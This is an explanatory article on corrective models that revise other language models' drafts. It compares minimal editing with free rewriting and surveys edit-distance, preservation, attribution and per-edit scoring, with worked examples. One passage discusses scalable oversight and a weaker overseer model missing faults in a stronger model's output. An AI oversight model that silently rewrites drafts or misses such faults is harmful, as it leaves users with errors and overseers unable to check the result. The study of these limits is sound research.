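# Minimal Editing or Free Rewriting in Corrective Models

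## What a corrective model does and what it may change

A corrective model, or corrector, is a language model that receives a task and a draft, which is somebody's attempt at the task, and returns the version that will be used. The draft may be a student's essay, but in most recent work it is written by another language model, called the upstream model. A user asks a question, the upstream model drafts an answer, and the corrector reads both and returns the only version the user sees. Because correction is separate from drafting, developers can add or replace a corrector without retraining the upstream model. They can even apply one to the output of a commercial model whose weights they cannot access, as Ji, Chen and colleagues did in *Aligner* (2024).

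The errors in a draft may be grammatical, factual or dangerous. *Seq2Edits* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2020) gives the grammatical example "After many years he still dream to become a super hero", which should read "After many years, he still dreams of becoming a super hero". A factual error might be a wrong date, as in an answer about the Berlin Wall that is sound except that it puts the fall of the Wall in 1990. For a dangerous error, suppose that nearly all of a page on bathroom mould is sensible advice worth keeping (open the window, wear gloves), but the last sentence recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas and could put the reader in hospital.

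*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) corrects factual errors with a pipeline in which a critic splits a finished answer into single claims and checks each one against retrieved documents. A second model then rewrites the answer with the false and unverified claims marked. For harmful content, *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) trains a router that assigns a response to one of six categories of harm, such as violence or social bias, and then switches on a small add-on for correcting that category. Correctors meant to make another model's output safer, more honest or more accurate are oversight models.

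### Four things a corrector can return

In the Berlin Wall example, the user asks when the wall fell and what triggered it, and the draft reads: "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1990. That evening an East German official told reporters that citizens could cross the border immediately, and crowds went to the checkpoints, where the guards let them through." The only error is the year, which should be 1989.

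The corrector can abstain, which means returning the draft unchanged. Here that would be a mistake because the draft has the wrong year, but if the year were right, abstaining would be the best choice. Campbell and colleagues explicitly allow for abstention, and their system can return the original response when the router finds no harm.

A corrective model can make a minimal edit, which is the smallest change that removes the error. For example, if it only changes 1990 to 1989, a reader who compares the two versions can check the correction quickly.

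A corrective model can see the draft and rewrite it freely, with no limit on what it changes: "The Wall came down on the night of 9 November 1989, after Günter Schabowski, a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party, announced at a press conference that citizens could leave at once. The border guards had no orders for the crowds that followed and in the end opened the gates." The year is now right and the account is fuller, but the rewrite also adds claims (a name, an office, the state of the guards' orders), and each could be wrong.

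The model can also discard the draft and write a new answer from the question alone, which might read, "It fell on 9 November 1989, after months of protest in East German cities and the opening of Hungary's border with Austria." The year is again right, but the answer leaves out the press conference, which was the best thing in the draft.

A free rewrite can look like a fresh answer yet repeat an error from the draft that the model would not have made by itself. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) give an example in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, where the question is how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is eleven, the squares of the primes up to 31. The upstream model, Llama-3.1-8B, lists the primes only as far as 29 and answers ten. Qwen3-8B answers eleven when working alone. When it reviews the Llama draft, it writes down the correct bound of 31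 but copies the list that stops at 29 and answers ten.

Minimal edits and free rewrites differ by degree, and where one becomes the other depends on what counts as an error. In the mould example, a corrector might delete the dangerous sentence or replace it with a warning, and one could defend either as minimal. Researchers in grammatical error correction have settled terms for this distinction. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe explain in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) that minimal editing changes only the ungrammatical spans, while fluency editing also changes grammatical text to make it read better.

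### The form of the output and the objective

Discussions of correctors tend to conflate the form of the output with the objective. A corrector may output a list of replacements or the whole text again, and its training or instructions may or may not penalise change. The form does not determine how much the corrector changes, so a list of replacements can add up to a rewrite, and a full-text output can keep most of the original wording.

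*Seq2Edits* represents a correction as a series of operations on spans of the draft. For the super-hero sentence, the operations are roughly these: keep the first three words, insert a comma, keep "he still", replace "dream" with "dreams", "to" with "of" and "become" with "becoming", and keep the rest. This format suits grammar correction, where only 10.5% of the tokens in a sentence change in Stahlberg and Kumar's training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 52% in their text simplification data. But the format does not limit how much a model can change. Stahlberg and Kumar point out that a series of edits can begin by deleting the entire source and then insert any new text, which amounts to a free rewrite.

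Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, put the same point formally for code. An edit format is a pair of functions. *Diff* takes the old code C and the new code C′ and produces a description of the change, and *Patch* applies the description to the old code, subject to the condition

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′.

Writing out the full code is then the special case in which Diff(C, C′) = C′. In their training method, AdaEdit, the model learns to use whichever description takes fewer tokens, and both produce the same new code. So the main reason to choose a list of edits is to save tokens and time. *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (2022) gives faster inference as an advantage of models that predict edit operations over models that write the output word by word, and Stahlberg and Kumar measured speed-ups of up to 5.2 times on grammar correction.

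The output format does have some effect. A model that retypes a long file has many chances to alter something by accident, but awkward formats can also reduce accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter code model to write bare line-numbered diffs, it passed 14% of their editing tests on average, against 57% when it wrote the full code. These are side effects of notation and don't settle how much the corrector is meant to change.

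That depends on the objective, and here code repair offers a clear example. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in working functions, so that they knew the smallest possible fix, and trained a model to repair them. The model writes out the repaired function and receives a reward of

r = 0.1 − e

if the function passes its tests. Here e is the excess edit distance: the share of tokens that the model changed, less the share that the smallest fix would change. A repair that fails the tests earns −0.2. It follows that a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a broken one. With this reward the average excess on unfamiliar kinds of bug was 0.050. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded correctness alone it was 0.189. The output was full text in both cases, and what differed was the price of change.

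A corrector that writes out the whole text can therefore still copy almost all of it from the draft. "Minimal editing" here means that the returned version differs little from the draft, whatever notation the corrector uses.

### What can happen to a draft

If a draft and its returned version are each either right or wrong, correction has four possible outcomes. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) list them for question answering as follows, except that they call the last cell "unrecovered".

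| | Returned version right | Returned version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft right** | Preserved | Harm |
| **Draft wrong** | Repair | Left wrong |

In one of their own test cases, the corrector replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The upstream model was asked for the second wife of Henry VIII and answered Anne Boleyn. The corrector had a retrieved passage that confirmed this answer, but changed it to Anne of Cleves, whose name appeared in the same passage.

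Most evaluations report only average accuracy before and after correction. The difference between those two figures equals the repair rate minus the harm rate, so it doesn't show how large either rate is. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues compare a system that repairs 3% of drafts and harms none with another that repairs 13% and harms 10%. Both raise accuracy by three points. If 600 of 1,000 drafts are right before correction, both systems return 630 right answers. The first makes none of the right drafts wrong, but the second gives a wrong answer to 100 people who would have had a right one, which is one in six of the drafts that needed no correction.

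The two systems should also be used differently, though average accuracy does not show this. The first can run on every draft because it does no damage. The second would reach 730 right answers if something blocked its 100 harmful corrections, so it is worth looking for a gate, meaning a rule or model that decides beforehand which drafts go to the corrector.

The table, however, records only whether an answer is right, not how much of it changed. Overcorrection means changing what was not wrong, and undercorrection means leaving an error in place. A prompt in *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), a study of grammar correction, describes them as "unnecessary changes" and "insufficient edits". Overcorrection need not produce a harm. Zhu and colleagues, who call it over-editing, describe a function that needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and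 a resampling step that no test required. Its version passed all five tests, so it counts as a repair in the table, but a reviewer still has to read 60 new lines and check that none of them breaks something the tests do not cover.

A corrector can also change too much and too little in the same draft, which is visible only when edits are counted individually. *CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts them this way for grammar correction. For example, a corrector given a paragraph with four errors might fix two, change the third to something that is also wrong, miss the fourth, and alter two phrases that were fine. It would score two out of four for hits, one out of four for wrong corrections and one out of four for undercorrection. It would score two out of five for overcorrection, because the denominator there is the number of edits the corrector made. Ye and colleagues tie the first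 three scores to grammaticality and overcorrection to faithfulness, reasoning that needless edits often alter the writer's meaning.

### How much should a corrector be allowed to change?

A corrective model could change only what is wrong, rewrite whenever it can produce something better, or adjust how much it changes to the state of the draft. The choice is more than a matter of taste and reading time because these models make mistakes, and their mistakes do more harm when the drafts are better.

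The second system above breaks one right draft in six and fixes about one wrong draft in three. If it kept those rates behind a better upstream model that gets 950 of 1,000 drafts right, it would fix about 16 drafts and break about 158, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 81%. A real corrector might well leave good drafts alone more often than this assumes. But *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, provides evidence for the general pattern. When five models revised their own answers, 342 answers got worse and 233 got better. The loss was greatest on the easy questions, where the first answer was most likely to be right. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was a fault the model had wrongly identified.

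The difficulty is greater when the upstream model is more capable than the corrective model. Zhang and Shrestha paired twelve open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters in 48 ways and had the weaker model of each pair review the stronger one's answers in mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. The reviewed answers were significantly worse than the stronger model's own in 22 pairings and better in 8. On average, review lowered the score by 1.6 points. In code, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 12 points. The weaker reviewers kept too many wrong drafts and also changed too many right ones. On questions that the reviewer could solve on its own but the upstream model could not, the final answer was right only 17% of the time, because the reviewer mostly kept the draft. On questions that only the upstream model could solve, the reviewer made 15% of the right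 drafts wrong.

Among pairs of similar ability, the reviewers that improved on the stronger model contributed their own right answers no more often than the reviewers that made things worse (23% of the time against 25%). But they left the stronger model's right answers intact more often, 92% of the time against 72%. This suggests that a weaker corrector succeeds largely by leaving right answers alone. Zhang and Shrestha tested general-purpose models with a prompt and no special training, on questions with a single checkable answer, so their figures do not establish what a trained corrector would do with a page of advice.

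*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight, a research programme in AI safety, as the study of techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones. It lists as a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseers. When a weaker model corrects a stronger one, a free rewrite leaves the final wording to the model that is less capable and no better vetted, and a person who wants to check the result must read everything again. A minimal edit is easy to inspect, but it removes only the faults that the weaker model detects. The stronger model may produce faults that the weaker one cannot detect, or that run through the whole answer and cannot be fixed by correcting a single sentence.

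## How the size and the value of a correction are measured

Researchers measure how much a corrector changed separately from whether the change was worth making, though a few measures combine the two. Most measures of size start from Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

### Counting the changes

Suppose the draft is "The Wall fell in 1990" and the corrector returns "The Wall came down in 1989". The distance in words is three, because the correction substitutes "came" for "fell", inserts "down", and substitutes "1989" for "1990". In longer texts the shortest list of edits is hard to see, so a program finds it with a table. Each row stands for a word of the draft and each column for a word of the correction, and each cell holds the distance between the two texts up to those words.

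| | (start) | The | Wall | came | down | in | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Wall** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **fell** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **in** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **1990** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The top row and the left column count up from zero, since it takes three insertions to turn nothing into three words. The program then fills in the rest from the top left. If the row's word matches the column's word, it copies the number from the cell diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise, it adds one to the smallest of the numbers to the left, above and on that diagonal. A step from the left inserts a word, a step from above deletes one, and a diagonal step substitutes one word for another. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the full texts, which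 is 3.

The same procedure works on characters. In this example it counts 10 character edits, eight to turn "fell" into "came down" and two to change the year. A minimal edit that changed only the year would count as one word edit or two character edits.

For code, Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting, then count tokens (keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks). A character count would treat replacing a long variable name as a larger edit than replacing a short one, though both are single changes. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), another study of code repair, counts lines, so one altered symbol counts as much as a new line.

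A raw edit count means little unless it is divided by the length of the text, but papers differ in which text they use. Three edits are 60% of the five-word draft but 50% of the six-word correction. Zhu and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. *QiMeng-PRepair* divides by the length of the buggy program, so the result can exceed 1 if the corrector adds a lot. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when both papers call them normalised edit distance.

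Levenshtein distance also has no operation for moving text. A corrector that takes a sentence from the end of a paragraph to the beginning has changed very little, but the program may have to delete and reinsert every word. Translation Edit Rate (TER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, proposed for machine translation, adds a block move that costs one edit, however long the block and however far it travels:

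TER = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations.

In the TER paper's example, the reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week", while the machine's version begins "This week the Saudis denied" and later omits the word "American". TER counts one move ("this week"), two substitutions ("the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia") and one insertion, which is four edits on a 13-word reference, or 31%. If moves weren't allowed, the count would be six. Finding the best set of moves takes too long in practice, so the program repeatedly makes whichever move most reduces the remaining distance.

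A rate of 31% is still high for a fluent sentence that lacks one adjective. Snover and colleagues attributed this to the reference, which is only one of many acceptable wordings, and asked annotators to edit the machine's output just enough to make it fluent and correct. Using these edited versions as references lowered the average edit rate of two translation systems from 49.6% to 33.5%, so about a third of the apparent error had come from the wording of the original references.

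Researchers often measure how much a corrector changed by computing TER between the draft and the corrected version. TER is unreliable on short texts, where one word can be a fifth of the total. *LocQE* (2026), a study of quality estimation for translated text, therefore uses chrF++ instead of TER. chrF++ scores the overlap of short character and word sequences.

### Preservation, attribution and excess distance

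Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that looks up evidence for a finished answer and edits whatever the evidence contradicts. To evaluate it they turned edit distance into a score for preservation. For a draft x and a revision y,

Pres(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0),

where Lev is the distance in characters. The floor at zero is there because a revision much longer than the draft can need more edits than the draft has characters.

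Preservation alone would favour an editor that never edits, so Gao and colleagues pair it with attribution, the degree to which retrieved evidence supports the text. They use an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one passage implies another. For each sentence of the revision they take the highest probability that any single piece of evidence gives it, and they average over the sentences. The two scores combine in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

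F1AP = 2 × Attr × Pres / (Attr + Pres).

An editor could reach perfect attribution by replacing the draft with one of the retrieved documents, since a document supports itself. The editor's preservation score would be close to zero, and so would its F1AP.

Preservation compares the revision with the draft and takes no account of how much change the draft needed. Excess distance, which Zhu and colleagues used in their training reward, does. Where C is the buggy program, G the known smallest repair, M the model's output and d the normalised token distance,

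E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

The table below applies these measures to the sentence about the Wall. Excess is counted in words and divided by the length of the longer text. The attribution scores are assumed to be 0.10 for a sentence the evidence contradicts and 0.95 for one it supports.

| Returned version | Character edits | Pres | Attr (assumed) | F1AP | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall fell in 1990 (unchanged) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
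| The Wall fell in 1989 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| The Wall came down in 1989 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The two corrected versions are equally true, and their F1AP scores differ only because of the words "came down". The unchanged draft has the lowest excess, so a corrector that missed every bug would get the best score. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by computing excess only for repairs that pass the tests. Developers who compared pairs of such repairs mostly found the one with lower excess easier to review. A small edit can still make a program harder to follow by adding a branch or a nested loop, so Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity. This is the score of the model's repair on a standard index of how hard code is to read, minus the score of the known repair.

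Excess distance is the better measure of overcorrection, but it needs a known minimal fix, which is seldom available outside artificial tests. Preservation works on any pair of texts, but it penalizes necessary changes as well as needless ones. Even the perfect correction above scores 0.90, and a perfect correction of a draft with errors throughout would score much lower.

It also does not measure changes in meaning. Gao and colleagues therefore ask human raters whether the revision fully keeps the intent of the draft, and set preservation to zero if it does not. They also note that an attributed claim can still be false if its source is wrong.

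Averages over a test set can hide individual bad edits. *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) sorts edits by thresholds on the same scores. An edit is "huge" if preservation is below 0.5, "good" if attribution rises by more than 0.3 while preservation stays above 0.7, and "bad" if attribution falls by more than 0.1. A bad edit is also "unnecessary" if attribution was above 0.9 before the edit. This definition is narrow, since it excludes edits that completely reword a well-supported draft and leave it just as well supported, which is clearly overcorrection.

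### Scoring each edit

In grammar correction, annotators mark the edits that a sentence needs, and a program compares them with the edits that the corrector made. Precision (P) is the share of the corrector's edits that match the annotators'. Recall (R) is the share of the annotators' edits that the corrector made. The usual summary is F0.5:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

It comes from a general formula in which 0.5 is the weight of recall relative to precision. The more familiar F1 weights them equally.

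The sentence from the previous section, "After many years he still dream to become a super hero", needs an added comma and three changed words, four edits in all. Suppose one corrector makes all of these except the comma. Another makes the same three edits and also changes "many years" to "all these years". A third makes only two of the four edits.

| Edits made | P | R | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
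| Three needed edits | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Three needed edits and one change of style | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two needed edits | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The change of style lowers F0.5 from 0.94 to 0.75, while missing another real error lowers it only to 0.83. Under F1 the order reverses, and the corrector that missed two errors scores lowest. Choosing F0.5 therefore favors correctors that change less, because it penalizes a needless edit more than an uncorrected error.

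"After all these years" is good English, and it counts as a mistake only because no annotator wrote it. The same edit might have counted as correct if the annotators had polished the style as well as the grammar. F0.5 also gives every edit the same weight, whether it adds a comma or reverses the meaning of the sentence.

### Quality gained per unit of change

If both the gain in quality and the size of the change are numbers, one can divide the first by the second. WMT (2025), the annual machine translation conference, did this in a task that asked entrants to correct machine translations with as few changes as possible. Its main measure was ΔCOMET, the rise in quality according to COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations. Beside this it considered the

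gain-to-edit ratio = quality gain / TER(draft, corrected version).

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that minimal editing proved difficult even though entrants received drafts with each error already marked and rated for severity.

Farooq and Kanojia (2026), in *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device*, use the ratio to study a small offline translator, with ΔCOMET as the gain. When a quick check flags a translation as doubtful, the device generates several alternatives and keeps the one most similar to the rest. On 1,012 English sentences translated into Spanish, the median ratio was +0.0053 with three alternatives, +0.0023 with five and +0.0048 with ten. Farooq and Kanojia conclude that generating fewer alternatives gives more targeted corrections, but the evidence is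 weak because the medians for three and ten are close and the median for five is lower than both.

With ten alternatives the median was positive but the mean was −0.0019. Farooq and Kanojia put this down to a long tail of large edits that gained little. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a large edit with a small gain has a ratio just above zero. The mean can only turn negative if some corrections made the translation worse, and the ones that weigh most are small edits, where the divisor is small. Suppose three corrections have these results:

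- a gain of 0.01 with a TER of 0.20, for a ratio of +0.05
- a gain of 0.02 with a TER of 0.40, for a ratio of +0.05
- a loss of 0.01 with a TER of 0.05, for a ratio of −0.20

The median is +0.05 and the mean is −0.03, although total quality rose by 0.02. The translator's results fit this pattern, since its average COMET score with ten alternatives rose slightly (by 0.0011, which was not statistically significant). As Farooq and Kanojia say, the median is a better guide to the typical correction, but it doesn't show the damaging ones, which a developer would want to see.

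The ratio is undefined for an unchanged draft because both gain and change are zero. Farooq and Kanojia compute it only for sentences that the system altered. Of the 1,012 sentences, the system altered 485 with three alternatives and 580 with ten. The ratio can therefore measure how efficiently a corrector edits, but not whether it was right to leave the other sentences unchanged.

### Where edit distance fails

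If a corrector changes "The Wall fell in 1989" to "The Wall fell in 1889", it alters one of 21 characters, and preservation is 0.95. If it writes "In 1989 the Wall came down" instead, the meaning stays the same, but the change takes five word edits (ignoring capitals). Since the original has only five words, preservation counted in words would be zero.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives a similar example from a recipe. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g takes one character and ruins the dish, whereas changing 200 g to 0.2 kg makes no difference to the cook. *LocQE* partly works around this problem by subtracting an extra 20 chrF++ points when it finds a corrected number, web address or term that should have stayed untranslated, which would catch the butter error but miss a dropped "not".

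Other measures try to compare meaning. Embedding similarity converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A model judge is a language model that reads both texts and rates how close they are in meaning. Laban and colleagues instead wrote a parser for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the similarity score. The comparison ignores the order of the ingredients and converts units, so 200 g matches 0.2 kg but not 800 g.

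They then checked how well the general methods agreed with these parsers. In their test, DELEGATE-52, a model edits a document and then reverses the edit, so a perfect model would return the original. From 9,851 results, they excluded those where the returned document was much shorter or longer than the original, since any method can detect such a large difference. On the remaining 4,600 or so, the rank correlation with the parsers was 0.47 for GPT-5.4 as a judge and about 0.40 for Levenshtein distance (1 would be perfect agreement). BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of single tokens, reached only 0.28, probably because it processes at most the first 512 tokens.

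Edit distance tended to be too harsh because it penalised rewording that left the content intact, while embeddings and model judges tended to be too lenient with documents that looked right but contained serious errors. This leniency is the greater danger when a corrector rewrites freely, because these methods are likely to pass a fluent rewrite with one wrong figure.

These correlations measure agreement with parsers that Laban and colleagues designed themselves, and a parser can't assess anything it fails to extract. Each kind of document also needs its own parser, which is feasible to write for recipes and ledgers but much harder for an essay or a page of advice.

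Entailment checks, which the comparison did not include, suit free text better. They work sentence by sentence, and a good entailment model should detect that evidence for 1989 contradicts 1889. But attribution covers only the sentences that remain in the revision, so a corrector can raise it by deleting a true sentence for which the search found no evidence, and the entailment score does not show that anything is missing.

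For most purposes it makes sense to report edit distance together with a measure of meaning. Edit distance is a fair estimate of how much a reader must recheck. Where a parser exists, it can test whether the content survived. Otherwise, entailment checks and human readers can do this.

### The unchanged draft as a baseline

A corrector that copies the draft unchanged preserves it perfectly and gets the draft's own quality score, which may be fairly good. Any evaluation of a corrector should therefore include the unedited draft as a baseline. WMT did this in its correction task and added a second baseline that translated the text from scratch.

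Chen and colleagues don't report a score for copying the draft unchanged, but it can be computed from their figures. On answers to factual questions, the unedited drafts had an attribution of 44.7 out of 100, so copying them, with a preservation of 100, would give an F1AP of 61.8. EFEC, an older editor trained largely on Wikipedia, raised attribution by 19 points but had an F1AP of 48.5, well below copying. RARR scored 67.2, only about five points above copying.

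*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) includes a baseline that copies the draft unchanged. The paper compares models that edit a draft by moving a cursor through it with models of the same size that write the whole text out again. One of its measures is SARI, which compares the words a system kept, added and deleted with a reference. On IteraTeR, a set of human revisions, copying scored 66.7 and no model did better. On a task of removing biased wording, copying scored 69.1, while the cursor models scored 66.5 and 68.7 and the rewriting models 49.0 and 57.2. The cursor models outscored the rewriting models largely because they changed less. On grammar items, both kinds of model beat copying by four to eight points.

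Scoring the unedited text as a baseline can also reveal that a corrector made it worse. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) studies correctors for machine translation in languages with little training data and reports each result as a change from the unedited translation. On one dataset, the output of an ordinary fine-tuned corrector had a TER of about 25.0 against the reference, while the unedited translations had 24.3, so the corrector had made them slightly worse.

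Under F0.5, by contrast, Diab's copying baseline scores zero, because a system that makes no edits makes no correct ones. A corrector therefore can't score well by copying its input, but it also gets no direct credit for leaving a correct sentence alone. Such sentences affect the score only when the corrector wrongly edits them, which lowers its precision.

Sometimes the copying score is high because of how the references were made. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for correcting translations into Indian languages, uses references that people made by editing the machine's output. Because these references stay close to the draft, a system that translates afresh from the source scores badly however good its translation is. Where the human editors often changed nothing, no system can beat the unedited draft. Such references can reasonably test whether a corrector edits as sparingly as a person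 would, but not whether a rewrite would have been better.

In DELEGATE-52, a model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score of 1. Laban and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps by whether the tested model had attempted the edit. The model had attempted it fully or partly in about 94% of them, but nearly 17% were only partial attempts. Because smaller changes are easier to reverse, these partial attempts may have made the models look more careful than they were.

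## The case for editing minimally

Designers of grammar-correction tasks, researchers who correct facts in finished answers, and maintainers of large software projects all prefer small changes, for partly different reasons. For example, a prompt in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, instructs the model to "make the SMALLEST possible edit to fix each error", keep the meaning and style, and return a sentence without errors unchanged.

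### Why CoNLL-2014 put precision first

Much of the field took its scoring from CoNLL-2014, a competition in which thirteen teams corrected essays by learners of English. *A Comprehensive Survey of Grammar Error Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls its test set the most widely used benchmark in the field. The organisers switched from F1, the measure used in 2013, to F0.5 to favour precision. *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) argues that users will accept a grammar checker only if its proposals are highly accurate, and that "neglecting to propose a correction is not as bad as proposing an erroneous correction".

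Ng and colleagues had in mind a second-language learner, one of the hundreds of millions of people studying English. They mention only user acceptance, but a learner is also badly placed to reject a wrong suggestion. Someone who isn't sure whether "discuss about" is correct English can't tell whether a correction is right, and may learn a wrong one.

False corrections were common at the time. The winning entry, from Cambridge, had a precision of 39.7%, so about six in ten of its edits matched nothing the annotators had marked. The entry from the Nara Institute had the second-highest recall, finding 29.4% of the errors, but its precision was only 21.6%. It came ninth, but would have come fifth if entries had been ranked by F1. Making very few edits also led to a low score. A French entry with 70% precision found under 2% of the errors and scored 7.8 out of 100.

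*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) repeats this reasoning for language models, but it doesn't apply to every corrector. A learner can decline a grammar checker's bad suggestion, whereas a corrective model returns the only version the user sees, which is a reason to want even higher precision. But the errors it misses can also be more serious. A missing article does little harm, while an instruction to mix bleach and ammonia is dangerous if the model leaves it in. We therefore can't assume that an oversight model does less harm by missing an error than by making a bad edit.

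### The author's intent

A draft reflects decisions that the corrector can't see. CoNLL-2014 had an error category for "unclear meaning", with the example "Genetic disease has a close relationship with the born gene." According to Ng and colleagues, nobody can correct this sentence without asking the writer. A free rewriter could easily turn it into good English, but only by guessing what the writer meant, and readers couldn't tell that the new meaning was a guess.

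Researchers who correct model-written text have the same aim. Gao and colleagues want a revision to keep the original intent and avoid "superfluous" changes, such as reordered words, a new style or extra information. Their editor first identifies the span that needs changing, and the system discards large edits (above 50 characters or half the length of the text). Chen and colleagues also want to preserve the intent "to the greatest extent possible".

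The argument for respecting the writer's intentions is strongest when a person wrote the draft, since that person meant something by it and can object to the result. It is doubtful whether a language model has intentions that anyone should respect, but the upstream model may have followed instructions or earlier turns of a conversation that the corrector never received, so wording that looks arbitrary may have a purpose.

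### Copying errors

A model that returns the whole text has to produce every token again, and any of them can go wrong. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, set out the arithmetic. If the model gets each token wrong with probability ε, and errors are independent (an error at one token makes an error at another neither more nor less likely), the chance of at least one error in T tokens is

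1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If a corrector gets one token in 2,000 wrong on average, regenerating a 400-token draft (roughly 300 words) has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.9995^400) of introducing at least one new error. If the corrector writes only a ten-token patch and a program inserts it into the draft, the chance is about 0.5%.

| Error rate per token | 400 tokens regenerated | Ten-token patch |
|---|---|---|
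| 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 0.05% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 0.23% | 60% | 2.3% |

The 0.05% rate is only an illustration, but the last row uses a rate measured in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026), where models reproduced essays while adding tags. GPT-2 altered 0.23% of the text and OPT 0.89%, but both are old models. Llama-3's rate was 7.2%, mostly because of malformed output rather than changed words.

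Newer models still make copying errors. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find passages in a document and reproduce them exactly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 56% of contract clauses. Clauses that stopped too early or ran on too long also counted as failures, so the score doesn't measure copying alone. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's average over four kinds of text from 60% to 95%, so developers can probably reduce a corrector's copying errors by training it to copy.

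The evidence is against assuming that errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that errors cluster where the model only slightly prefers one token to another. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made more mistakes the more a string repeated itself. They deliberately tested repetitive strings, so their results apply better to tables and logs than to prose. If errors cluster in this way, then at the same average error rate, the drafts with errors contain several each, and 18% overestimates the share of drafts with any.

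Length can push the figure the other way. When Haque and colleagues asked models to copy long decimal numbers into a program, gpt-oss-120b copied every number from a list of 100 in every run, but never copied a full list of 300. If the error rate were constant and low enough to explain the first result, nearly all the longer runs would have succeeded too. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on output length may account for some of these failures. They also point out that such errors are easy to miss, because a program with a wrong constant usually still runs.

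The calculation supports only a choice about the form of the output, which is to print patches instead of retyping the text. A corrector that changes one word but prints the whole text still runs the full 18% risk. A free rewriter isn't trying to copy most of the tokens, so a changed word is not in itself an error. The risk is that it will misstate the facts, figures and qualifications that it has to carry over into new wording. There are fewer of these than tokens, but the chance of getting each one wrong may be much higher than 0.05%.

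### A weaker corrector

Gao and colleagues built their system to work on the output of any model, so that it could "stand on the shoulders of giant LMs" without modifying them. This suggests a reason for a weaker corrector to change little, since each edit replaces the stronger model's text with text that is only as good as the corrector can write.

A weaker model can reproduce what a stronger one knows by copying it, but paraphrasing risks introducing errors. Suppose a strong model's proof states that an inequality holds "for almost every x", a technical phrase that allows a negligible set of exceptions. A weaker corrector then changes this to "for every x", which makes the statement false. The corrector needed to understand the phrase to reword it safely, but not to copy it.

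Gao and colleagues' system does not test this, because its editor ran on PaLM, one of the models whose drafts it corrected. Zhang and Shrestha's pairings are better evidence, because the weaker reviewers that helped were mostly the ones that left correct answers intact. A weaker corrector may still have information the stronger model lacked, such as a retrieved document with the right date, and a small edit is enough to add that information.

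### Review and attribution

Software maintainers have written rules about how much one change may contain. According to Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches*, each patch should be "conceptually small and amenable to a one-line description". If a patch fixes a critical security bug but also rearranges data structures and reformats the code, reviewers may well pass over it and lose the fix. The same documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* sets stricter rules for stable releases. A patch may have at most 100 lines including context, must fix only one thing, and may not include spelling or whitespace clean-ups. Google's *Small CLs* (a CL is one submitted change) allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone.

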